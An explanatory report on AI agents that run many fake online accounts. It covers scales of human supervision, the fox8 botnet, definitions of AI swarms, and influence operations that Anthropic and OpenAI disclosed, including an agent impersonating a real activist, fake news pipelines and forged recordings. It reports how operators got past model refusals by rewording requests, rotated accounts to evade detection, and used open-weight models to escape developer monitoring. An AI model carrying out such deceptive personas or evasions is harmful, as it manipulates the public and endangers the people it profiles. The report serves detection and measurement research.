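# AI agents that run many online accounts with little human supervision

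## What a multi-account operation involves and how to measure human supervision

In a multi-account operation, one person or organisation, the operator, controls many online accounts that appear to belong to separate people or bodies. The operator sets the goal and provides the money, software and any staff. Each account has a persona, an invented identity with a name, picture, life story, opinions and writing style. Some operators want to sell something or defraud people. Others run influence operations, which are attempts to shape opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them.

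For years, an operator needed either staff to type messages or a program to send them on a schedule. AI agents are another option. An agent is an AI model with tools, such as a browser, a memory and account logins, that takes many steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one. Researchers have not agreed on a definition, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s. It quotes two current versions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasises that the models direct their own processes and use of tools. Tools matter most for running accounts, because a chatbot can draft a post without them but needs a login to publish it, read the answers and reply.

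### Troll farms and scripted bots

The best-known operation run by people is Russia's Internet Research Agency, a troll farm, or office whose staff post under false names. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) reports that the agency began in 2013 by renting space in Saint Petersburg, and that it bought credit card and bank account numbers from online sellers. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that one percent of users saw 70 percent of the content from the agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The paper adds that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, so the lack of a detected effect on votes does not prove that it failed.

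Scripted bots were the cheap alternative. Software controls these accounts by fixed instructions, such as to send a given text, follow a given account or repeat a slogan. In 2018 a Mexican operator showed on video how he coordinated automated Twitter activity from a spreadsheet. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off that operators then faced. Bots were repetitive and bad at conversation. People wrote more plausible messages, but they were slow and expensive, and a small staff could not easily pass for a crowd of different people over many months.

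### The stages of an operation

Nimmo and Hutchins divide online operations into ten phases, based on the cases that investigators at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, regularly handle. Their scheme covers scams and espionage as well as propaganda, because they hold that very different operators share basic needs, such as getting online, acquiring accounts and disguising them. Not every operator goes through every phase. The scheme includes only activity that investigators can observe or demonstrate with high confidence, and it has no separate phase for drafting texts or judging results. *IO Factory*, a simulation of influence campaigns, also has ten phases, but they include narrative design, adaptation and evaluation. The simulation starts with reconnaissance, whereas Nimmo and Hutchins put accounts first because an operator usually needs one before looking around a social network.

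Together they yield eight stages. The operator first obtains accounts, either by registering them or by taking over existing ones, so the price of accounts and how quickly platforms remove them both matter. The operator then builds personas. An Iranian espionage operation that Meta disrupted in 2021 used personas posing as recruiters, journalists, medical staff and an aerobics instructor, and kept up the same persona on several platforms so that each profile made the others more credible. Next, the operator makes the accounts look ordinary by giving them activity unrelated to the campaign. Spamouflage, a Chinese operation, mixed its political videos with landscapes and harmless sayings.

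Operators first research their targets. The Internet Research Agency recorded the size of American social media groups, how often they posted and how many comments a post drew. Operators then write the content, or sometimes have outsiders write it. In 2020 the agency recruited unwitting freelance journalists for an invented news site called PeaceData. Operators post and reply with varying degrees of care. Nimmo and Hutchins use the term "post and pray" for careless posting, such as when a Russian operation placed a blog about European politics on a forum about Pakistan's civil service. Operators may then read the response and change their approach. Finally, they replace accounts that have been removed. After Twitter took down one Spamouflage persona, the operators acquired older accounts, gave them the same name and picture, and announced, "This is my new account."

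Operators can get through these stages in very different ways. Suppose a consultant controls 200 accounts and wants the residents of a mid-sized city to believe that their neighbours oppose a planned tram line.

| Stage | By hand | By fixed script | By an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining accounts | She registers or buys each one | A program works through a sign-up form | The agent works out each site's sign-up steps as it meets them |
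| Building personas | She invents 200 residents | A program combines names, jobs and districts from lists | The agent writes each life story and keeps it in memory |
| Making accounts look ordinary | She chats about football and the weather | A program posts stock remarks at set times | The agent comments on local news in each persona's manner |
| Choosing targets | She reads neighbourhood groups and picks some | A program searches for the word "tram" | The agent compares groups and picks those with undecided members |
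| Writing | She types every message | A program fills in templates | The agent writes for the conversation at hand |
| Posting and replying | She logs in and out all day | A program posts from a queue and ignores questions | The agent posts, reads the answers and argues back |
| Reading the response | She notices which complaints catch on | A program counts likes | The agent drops the cost argument and turns to noise |
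| Replacing removed accounts | She starts again with a new resident | A program activates the next account on a list | The agent moves the persona's story to a new account |

If each account posts once and replies twice a day, the consultant needs 600 messages a day. At two minutes each, they take 20 hours to type, which is why operators who wrote messages by hand needed an office full of people. A script can send all 600 easily, but a resident who asks a persona which street it lives on will get no answer or a wrong one.

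The script is automated but has no autonomy. Automation means that software carries out a step, while autonomy means that software also decides what the step will be. Software can also make nearly all the decisions without posting anything itself. For example, an agent might pick the groups, choose the arguments and draft every reply while the consultant pastes the texts in by hand. "Decision" and "choice" here mean only that the instructions left something open and the software's output settled it, which implies nothing about whether the software has a mind.

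### Three questions about supervision

A label such as "AI-run" therefore explains little about any real operation. Three questions get further:

1. Which stages did software perform?
2. Who made the choices within them?
3. How often did a person step in?

Engineers have long graded human supervision of machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a newer five-level scale, by Feng and colleagues, in terms of the human's role. At the lowest level, the person commands each task. At the second, the person and agent plan together. At the third, the agent leads and asks for advice, and at the fourth it acts subject to approval. At the highest level, the person only watches. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design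 decision, separate from the model's capability, so we can't infer who was in charge of an operation from the fact that it used a powerful model. A single grade also doesn't fit a whole operation, since the consultant might leave all the writing to an agent and still pick every target herself.

The third question seems to require only counting. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), an experiment with agents that sent messages for their users, compared three arrangements: the user approved every message, only those that might expose private information, or none. Approving every message is feasible in the tram case, since 600 messages at ten seconds each take an hour and forty minutes a day. With 10,000 accounts posting at the same rate, approvals would take 83 hours a day. Tens of thousands of busy accounts are therefore at least some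 evidence that nobody was checking them, but a few hundred are not.

Counts of human interventions can also mislead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They had stopped checking each action and started watching for trouble. Supervision therefore appears to fall with experience if measured only by approvals, and to rise if measured only by interruptions. Counts also ignore how much each intervention matters. One message a week from the consultant, telling the agent to drop the tram and attack the mayor, matters more than many routine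 approvals.

For most operations, the answer to the third question will be an estimate, and its quality will depend on whose records it uses. Anthropic warns that an agent that looks autonomous in the company's own data may have a human reviewer at a later stage that the company can't see. A social media platform sees the accounts and posts but has to guess what produced them.

### fox8, a network of language-model bots

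The fox8 network of 2023 is a good first test because it used a language model but no agents. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found it because its operator had failed to filter out ChatGPT's refusals. ChatGPT turned down forbidden requests with a stock sentence, which the bots then posted as tweets. Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model" and got 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100 of these accounts, 76 percent probably belonged to people sharing something ChatGPT had written. Some of the others repeatedly linked to the same three dubious news sites, and a search for every account that did so produced a network of 1,140 accounts.

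The accounts promoted cryptocurrency, used selfies copied from other sites, and followed and replied to one another. Most were more than seven years old, but the three news sites dated only from February 2023, which suggests that the operator acquired old accounts instead of opening new ones.

Software evidently did the writing, posting and replying, but it had few choices to make. The fox8 accounts varied much less than human accounts in their mix of original tweets, replies and retweets. Yang and Menczer suspect that a single probabilistic rule determined the type and frequency of activity for all of them. ChatGPT wrote the text, and its refusals suggest that it had no working browser. Of the 1,205 tweets in which accounts gave themselves away, about 12 percent were complaints that the model could not do what the prompt required, such as opening Twitter to read a tweet.

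Nobody outside the operation knows how often a human intervened, but an operator who read the posts before they went out would hardly have let hundreds of refusals through. fox8 thus seems to have had very light supervision and almost no autonomy. The phrase "minimal human oversight" does not distinguish such a network from one made up of capable agents.

The fox8 botnet may not be typical, since Yang and Menczer caught a careless operator and say that others may be more careful. They also could not guarantee that a model wrote all the content. The other methods they tried for finding similar accounts worked poorly. Botometer, a standard bot detector, rated nearly all the fox8 accounts as human. A method built on OpenAI's text classifier did well on a test set that was half bots, but it flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts. When Yang and Menczer inspected the 250 highest-scoring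 accounts by hand, only a few looked suspicious.

### Coordinated inauthentic behavior

Platforms have their own terms for such networks, and Meta's are the most influential. Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) defined coordinated inauthentic behavior as a joint attempt to manipulate what the public discusses, made for strategic reasons and relying mainly on fake accounts. The fake accounts distinguish such attempts from ordinary campaigning. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* quotes the researcher Shannon McGregor, who pointed out that campaigns ordinarily ask supporters to post together.

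Meta has since loosened the term. Its current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy requires that false identities be central to a particularly sophisticated deception, and that operators use adversarial methods to escape detection or seem authentic. It no longer requires that they chiefly aim to manipulate public debate. A network like fox8, which pushed cryptocurrency, might therefore fit the current wording, though it would have fitted the older wording poorly. The 2022 report also described people coordinating with one another, which doesn't fit one consultant and her software well, whereas the current policy refers to a network under the control of "the same individual or individuals". Neither version mentions automation, so when Meta announces that it has removed such a network, the term alone doesn't answer any of the three questions about supervision.

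### AI swarms, and how to measure them by degree

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, whose article *Science* published in 2026, set out to define what agents would add. A malicious AI swarm, in their account, is a set of AI-controlled agents that meets five conditions:

- it maintains lasting identities and memory;
- it coordinates towards shared objectives while varying its tone and content;
- it adapts in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to what people reply;
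- it operates with minimal human oversight;
- it can deploy across platforms.

They contrast this with classic coordinated inauthentic behavior, which depended on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts. The contrast is useful because fox8 does not meet the definition's adaptation condition, however much or little its operator checked. But the definition is hard to apply to evidence because it sets no threshold for "minimal" and provides no way to classify a case that meets three conditions and half of a fourth.

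Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) respond in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* by treating the conditions as matters of degree, along five dimensions. Multiplicity means that there are several agents or personas, and coordination means that they serve one objective. Persistence means that identity, memory and assigned roles last over time. Adaptation means change in response to feedback. Collective agency, the hardest to define, is the system's capacity to divide up tasks, share information and revise tactics with less continuous human direction than a conventional operation needs. Deployment across platforms is no longer part of the definition, but is one of several possible signs of coordination.

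They also propose a scale with four levels. At the first, people use AI to write or translate messages. At the second, many accounts keep distinct identities, but people still largely direct them. At the third, agents change messages or targets in response to engagement and coordinate across accounts with less supervision. At the fourth, which they consider speculative, swarms revise their own intermediate goals. A large volume of AI-written political posts is not a swarm by this standard, nor is a set of accounts that repost messages from a central source on a schedule, nor a staff of people who each use AI to run several accounts. fox8 reaches the second level at most.

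The ladder is an improvement, but it combines how elaborate the network is with how much people direct it, and these can vary separately. A single persona with no supervisor, for example, has no obvious place on it. Researchers can check whether an account's persona stays consistent and how it reacts to correction, and they can look for synchronised timing and divided roles across the network. But the signs that distinguish a swarm from a well-run troll farm, that the system shares information and reassigns tasks, are mostly in the operator's own logs. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues suggest watching how the division of labour changes after a platform removes accounts. They found no clear evidence, as of October 2026, that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale, and they expect mixtures of people and AI to come first.

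### The Breakout Scale

How an operation works is one matter, and how far it gets is another. For the latter, investigators commonly use the scale that Ben Nimmo proposed in 2020 in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*. It sorts influence operations by their spread beyond the place where they started:

| Category | How far the operation spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
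| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

Investigators can assign a category as soon as they find an operation, using evidence that others can check. They don't need to know what the operator hoped to achieve or, for the first five categories, show that anyone changed their mind. If the consultant's 200 accounts stay inside one neighbourhood group, her operation is in Category One. If a candidate for mayor repeats the accounts' complaints, it is in Category Five, and if the council then suspends the tram line, it is in Category Six.

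That suits operations that seek a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it suits others less well, citing a 2025 remark by Anthropic that investigators need additional measures for operations that build relationships and join communities. If the consultant's agents never posted anything popular but spent six months in friendly private conversation with 300 undecided residents, the Breakout Scale would leave her in Category One, the same category as a spammer whom nobody read. Patient conversation with many people at once used to require a large staff, so the scale is weakest for the kind of work where agents would save an operator the most labour.

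## Operations that Anthropic and OpenAI found among their own users

In April 2025 Anthropic disclosed that it had banned an operator who ran influence operations for paying clients through more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), the operator used Claude, the company's AI model, to write the accounts' comments and to choose whether each account would like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts.

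An account that answers only the posts its supposed owner would care about is more believable than one that answers on a timer. People scrolling through a feed pass over nearly everything, whereas the fox8 accounts probably followed one random rule about when to post. Until recently, a person had to read the posts and decide which to answer. If each of 100 personas came across 50 posts a day, an employee who took ten seconds over each of the 5,000 decisions would need almost 14 hours.

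Claude based these decisions on the personas. Each had a distinct political alignment, which Claude helped to keep consistent across platforms, so two personas could react differently to the same post. Claude then wrote any comment in the appropriate language. It also wrote prompts for image generators and evaluated the resulting images, which a person would otherwise have had to do. The service's clients were in several countries, none of them the United States. They had different aims, and the service kept a separate set of narratives for each. Anthropic thought that the narratives looked like those of state-affiliated campaigns but did not confirm that any state was paying.

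Software built the personas, picked the posts to answer and wrote the answers, making choices at each stage. People found the clients and set the political line. It is unclear how often they stepped in after that. Anthropic says users had begun to run such networks "semi-autonomously", but gives no count of approvals or corrections. One employee could have read the comments from a hundred accounts before they went out, but reviewing every decision to ignore a post would have defeated the purpose of automating the work.

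The operation "engaged with" tens of thousands of authentic accounts, and none of its content went viral. The first figure counts the people the personas approached, not those who answered or changed their minds. If the total was 30,000, each persona approached about 300 people. The operator preferred long-running engagement and moderate political opinions to virality, so the lack of a viral post is weak evidence of whether the clients got what they paid for.

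### Automated content in Malaysia and Bangladesh

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine more influence operations, which the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Those behind them include governments, state media, advertising and technology firms, domestic political operators and an exile movement. Some used Claude to build or feed automated systems, and two of these show how much can be automated without giving the AI much autonomy.

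In the larger operation, the operators used Claude mainly for software engineering. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold access to an election platform aimed at Malaysia and described it in company documents as "military-grade". The platform managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse. The operators loaded the platform with census and electoral data, including millions of voter records, to exploit divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. They also produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society organisations.

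The operators used Claude Code to build the dashboards they used to run the accounts. New accounts behaved like ordinary ones for a while before they did any political work. One setting fixed how many artificial views each target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for a million views on the sitting prime minister's account. For the news site, a program collected real Malaysian reporting, had Claude rewrite it several times and published the result under invented names. The site also carried articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets with the attribution removed.

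Claude therefore had a lot of freedom while it was writing the software. Once the software worked, a person could choose the target and enter the number of views, and fixed code could do the rest. Anthropic says that the operators used Claude both to build the account network and to run it, but doesn't describe Claude choosing individual replies for personas. The thousand accounts in Malaysia are therefore weaker evidence of agents running accounts than the hundred accounts of 2025.

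The clearest evidence of human involvement is the operator's response to Claude's refusals. Claude declined several requests, including some after it had identified a dossier as material for political defamation, and the operator negotiated milder wording and continued. This shows that someone intervened while the platform was being built, but not how often anyone checked the accounts later. The dashboards recorded millions of likes and views for one senior official, but those figures came from the operator's own tools, and the platform was designed partly to manufacture views. Anthropic put the operation in Category Two of the Breakout Scale.

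One person in Gaibandha District ran the Bangladeshi operation, producing fake news in Bengali that favoured the Awami League, the party that fell from power in the 2024 uprising. The operator's program, fake_news_3.py, sent requests to Claude and got back a fixed package of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The operator then turned the material into audio and video for rural supporters with limited literacy, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake."

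Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, or about 100 runs of the program. A second script queued YouTube videos a month or more ahead. Anthropic writes that the operation ran "semi-autonomously with minimal human oversight", which seems right in the sense that a person rarely needed to act. But the program requested the same package each time, regardless of what had happened to the last one. Anthropic describes no step in which the program read viewers' comments or changed its subject in response, and a schedule fixed so far ahead would have left little room for that.

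Like fox8, this operation combined light supervision with hardly any autonomy, but it used a better model. The 29 accounts in the case were accounts with Anthropic, not fake Bangladeshi personas, and the operator rotated them to get around usage limits and detection. Videos that matched the output appeared on several channels across Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, so the operation received a Category Three rating, one category above the Malaysia case. Anthropic found no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond those channels' own audiences, and could not identify which channels had published the full output.

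### Agents with lasting memory

The closest match to the 2025 service is a network linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exile opposition movement, and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran. At least four of the people involved worked for the council's official media. They shared an agent platform called Viktor, which ran on Claude. Users gradually added banned words, approved sources, rules for managing accounts and advice on avoiding detection to each workspace's memory files, so the agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session.

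The files also changed how the network coordinated. Anthropic found the same playbook in every workspace and no visible coordination between the users' accounts, whereas a troll farm needs managers to tell staff what to say. One user loaded the MEK's founding doctrine into memory as "strategic base data" for the others. Anthropic says the people producing content in such set-ups don't need to know one another.

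Someone in the network also had the agent impersonate a real activist. The agent read roughly 8,400 of his Telegram posts to copy his style, was told in Persian that it was now him, and then held live political conversations with his contacts from a clone of his account. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an impersonator. The network analysed 51,944 archived messages from these conversations to write psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. It also collected material from more than 500 social media channels and sorted individuals by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. Such files are dangerous to people whose government jails members of the opposition, no matter who holds them.

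The software in this operation kept up the false identity, wrote content, replied to people and studied their responses. Because a reply in a live conversation depends on what the other person has just written, the agent had to decide far more than the Bangladeshi program did. This was still one of the most heavily managed of the nine operations. Correctors passed content to managers, and a committee approved it. Anthropic does not say whether the committee also saw individual Telegram replies before they went out. Checking each one would have slowed the chat and perhaps raised suspicion, so the review may have covered only the public posts.

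Each case meets only some of the conditions in the definition of an AI swarm. The Bangladeshi program ran with minimal oversight, but it did not adapt and showed no sign of lasting personas. The exile network had lasting memory, shared objectives, and a false identity that responded to people, but it worked under a committee. A ranking based only on how often people intervened would treat the Bangladeshi program as the more autonomous system.

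An operation directed from the United Arab Emirates used memory differently. One person maintained an assistant called Deadshot on a private platform, with a master file that gave Claude the same mission across hundreds of sessions, which was to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, worldwide. Anthropic calls Deadshot a "persona", but the name referred to the operator's own tool, not an identity presented to the public. The file gave the model context at the start of each session, but it also set the message in advance, so the operation used memory more to repeat that message than to learn.

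The operator used Claude to write intelligence briefs, profile 18 members of the European Parliament and compile dossiers on UN experts who had criticised Emirati conduct in Sudan. The operator also created a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one and published state-written human rights reports under its name. About 300 centrally funded, inauthentic influencer accounts amplified the campaign. Anthropic links the operation with high confidence to Emirati government officials, partly because the master file named senior officials as recipients.

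Most of this is staff work for one official project, and a person evidently supplied topics and read results throughout. Anthropic describes who funded and coordinated the 300 accounts, but it does not describe software that chose their replies. On 4 June 2026, accounts posted near-identical graphics under a single hashtag, as coordinated accounts did long before AI agents. Anthropic rated the operation Category Three.

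The most serious and least certain part of the case is the testimony Claude wrote for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Neither speech was to mention the UAE. Anthropic refers in its overview of trends to ghost-written testimony delivered in a live session of the council, but says in the case study that it cannot confirm whether any of the testimony reached its intended audience. If council officials heard it and acted on it, the operation would belong in a higher category.

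### All nine operations

The other five cases involved even less autonomy. The table uses Anthropic's ratings; the company gave none to the Russian state-media case.

| Operation | What Claude mainly did | What people mainly did | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio campaign, Central African Republic | Turned talking points into scripts, posts and staff contracts | Chose topics and broadcast the material | Four |
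| LKM Company, France: about 70 fake news sites | Wrote and rewrote articles to a fixed format | Served clients and chose political slants | Two |
| Election platform, Malaysia | Built account software and rewrote news | Set targets and numbers of views | Two |
| Russian state-media desks | Drafted articles, captions and scripts | Supplied sources, edited and broadcast | None given |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Wrote plans, manuals and messages | Directed campaigns and ran distribution | Three |
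| Fake-news pipeline, Bangladesh | Wrote headlines, stories and image prompts in batches | Wrote the program and rotated Claude accounts | Three |
| MEK-linked network | Impersonated an activist, profiled people and wrote posts | Updated memory files and reviewed content | Two |
| Political posts, Kenya | Turned prepared points into batches of 50 tweets | Chose the message and hashtags | One |
| UAE-directed network | Wrote briefs, testimony and profiles | Set the doctrine and funded accounts | Three |

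The Central African operation has the highest rating because it had a radio station. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui used Claude to prepare daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, which passed for local journalism. The operator also had Claude write job descriptions, score the staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss. None of these tasks requires many personas. Across the nine cases, Anthropic found the widest authentic reach where state media distributed the content through radio, satellite or global television.

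LKM, a digital advertising agency in France, had many more accounts but much less success. It paired about 70 invented newsrooms with 70 X accounts and had more than 250 other accounts to comment on their articles. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes, with the tone changed for each region. Real newsrooms would be very unlikely to publish such similar articles so close together by chance, but a central program can do it easily.

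In Kenya, the operator supplied topics, talking points and hashtags, and Claude turned them into exactly 50 posts, sometimes in a small page with a button for copying them all. The same template was also used to advertise retail brands. The button suggests that a person, or at least some tool outside Claude, did the posting.

### OpenAI's cases of 2026

OpenAI's disclosures from the same year contain less that resembles agent work. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which OpenAI published in June, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group produced comments and images that blamed AI data centres for rising household electricity prices. Its operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for posts by supposed Americans from various backgrounds, according to OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign*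 (2026). The other group criticised US tariffs and told ChatGPT to show President Trump but leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. It was linked to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

Operators in the June cases asked for some automation. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) mentions requests for code to log in automatically and manage interactions on several platforms, along with routine jobs such as extracting usernames for spreadsheets. The operators also had ChatGPT draft and polish reports on their own work. Such code can run an account without letting a model decide what the account does, so it fits the older pattern of scripted bots, with better writing. OpenAI put the tariff campaign in Category One and found little or no engagement with most of its posts. It found no meaningful breakout for the data centre campaign either. OpenAI depends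 on data centres and was a target of the false claims, which gave it a reason to publicise two campaigns that achieved little.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in August. Users in Russia used ChatGPT to generate posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with an address in Israel. They also generated replies to real users of Substack, a newsletter platform, and logos for a dozen Telegram channels. The articles on the institute's website did not come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name.

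Outsiders could check part of this, which is unusual for evidence that starts in a company's private logs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the institute's website listed at least three of the council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. Fortune (2026) contacted another listed author, who had not known the site was using her name, and noticed that some listed experts had died before the institute existed. The institute rejected the claim that it was not a legitimate think tank. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category Three. The social media posts got few views, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

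The first Category Five operation that OpenAI disrupted came in October. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls it Dark Clark, after Mia Clark, the fake persona through which Russian operators appear to have controlled a body called the Social Research Center. The center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the center had real employees there, who apparently did their research in good faith and did not know who employed them. Most of the center's published material seems to have been their original work.

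The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign content with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But ChatGPT did help produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group released a fake recording of a water company employee saying the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government denied. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026) also describes fake recordings of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians.

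The operators claimed to have emailed schools in Lima in the name of the regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. The forged email was as effective as any recording, and more effective than LKM's hundreds of comment accounts.

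In the Iranian case from the same disclosure, the operators used ChatGPT to refine long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to write to editors as seven invented journalists. They placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. They also generated batches of social media comments. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. The same operators used the same model for both, so the articles probably rated higher because editors gave them an audience that the comment accounts did not have. The rating scale may also explain part of the difference, since mainstream publication counts towards a higher category even if few people read the piece. Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. OpenAI also finds that, across the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed in two and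 a half years, those that get into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts.

The 2025 service, Anthropic's nine cases and these five from OpenAI make fifteen operations. In two of them, the 2025 service and the exile network, a model decided from moment to moment how false identities behaved towards real people. The Bangladeshi and French operators and the Malaysian news site used software that called a model to fill in a fixed form. The UAE operator had a standing doctrine file but evidently still worked session by session. Most of the remaining use was drafting, translation, planning, office work and coding. OpenAI concluded that its October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

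The models were capable of more, as shown by cyberattacks that Anthropic describes in the same September report. Groups of agents searched for weaknesses, broke in and stole data from several victims at once, for hours or days, with minimal human input. People still chose the targets and reviewed the results. One possible reason for the difference is that agents get more feedback during a cyberattack. An agent learns at once whether a stolen password works, but it learns very little when nobody replies to its comment about Kenyan electricity tariffs.

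### Why so few people responded

Most of the influence content Anthropic found in its nine cases drew little or no authentic engagement. The company says this is because it often catches operations while their operators are still assembling them. That must be true of some, but it fits the French network less well. LKM registered the network's sites in mid-2025 and created most of its X accounts in June and July, while Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December 2025 onwards. The network therefore had at least four months, and it published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 per site. Anthropic says it acted before the network could build an authentic audience, but one would expect a real local news site with that much output to have some readers by then.

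A simpler explanation is that finding readers was always harder than producing text. Claude can write 50 tweets in seconds, but it can't supply people who want to read them, and new accounts start with no followers. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but leaves open whether the campaigns influence public opinion. Low engagement does not settle that question for the exile network, where a few dozen private conversations could matter a great deal to the people in them. It is better evidence against the influence of the fake newsroom and commenter networks, which needed an audience and mostly failed to find one.

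### What developer logs can and cannot show

Unlike others who investigate influence operations, AI developers can read the instructions that operators give their models. A platform might suspect that an account is fake, but Anthropic could see someone tell the agent that it was now a particular activist. Logs of these instructions are strong evidence of which stages a model performed and what the operator had already decided. Developers can also use them to detect an operation before it publishes anything.

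Anthropic acknowledges that once an operation goes live, it can no longer observe it directly and depends on public sources and other companies' data. It matched some of Claude's output for the Russian state-media desks to published items, including a Telegram post with about 2,000 views and text that went out on air, but could not tell what share of the outlets' total output had passed through Claude. Anthropic can also miss work done before an operator starts using Claude. In the Central African case, reused templates and standing instructions indicated that the operator had done most of the planning offline before sending any prompt.

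Human supervision is especially easy to miss, because reviewers may work where the developer can't see them. If an employee rewrites a draft and shows it to a manager before posting, the developer's log may look the same as if a program had posted the draft immediately. The committee in the exile network is visible because its members left traces in their sessions.

Operators' claims about their own success need even more caution. The Russians behind the Social Research Center took credit in their internal reports for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI looked for press coverage and official denials instead. They had superiors to impress, just as the Malaysian platform's makers had customers to impress. Intentions can be just as hard to judge. In a surveillance case from the same September report, Anthropic found more than 255 invented social media accounts and took them as a sign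 that a company was stockpiling accounts for later use. But in its list of the account names, Anthropic describes them as part of a synthetic training corpus and says that it did not assess them to have been used operationally.

Each developer also sees only the work that reaches its own models. The Bangladeshi operator probably took Claude's image prompts to another company's model, because Claude did not generate images. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI passed on a tip about a repeat offender on its platform. Such tips help, but they depend on someone at one of the companies noticing the activity first.

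The companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its cases are not typical misuse and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. The share of agent-run operations, two in fifteen, therefore can't be used to estimate how common agents are among influence operators. Choosing novel cases probably makes AI use look more sophisticated than it usually is. Detection may have the opposite effect, because operators who give themselves away are easier to catch, such as the Iranians who repeatedly named their institutions in conversation with Claude. A careful operator with well-run agents would be the least likely to appear in the reports.

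Such an operator could also avoid the companies by using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on private hardware. The model's developer then receives no prompts, cannot ban the user and has nothing to report. Operators with the most to hide have the most reason to switch, and as more of them do, these disclosures will become less representative of all such operations. Evidence about those who switch has to come from platforms such as Meta, which can see the accounts but not the prompts, from people who find the operators' files by chance, and from mistakes like the refusals that fox8 posted as tweets.

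## Campaigns of 2026 attributed to Iran, China and Israeli companies

On 18 September 2026, The New York Times published an investigation by Frenkel, Tan and Volz into influence campaigns that used agents built on Chinese open-weight models. US officials and security researchers attributed the campaigns to state-backed groups in Iran and China and to two private companies in Israel. The agents operated on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. If the models ran on private hardware, no AI developer could have discovered the campaigns by reading its users' prompts.

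The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), a summary of the investigation, reports the officials' boldest claim, that this was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign, from creating the accounts to coordinating the messages. The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) reports a slightly weaker claim, that the agents did nearly the entire process. The difference matters because a single stage left to people could be choosing targets or interpreting results, which require much of the judgement in a campaign.

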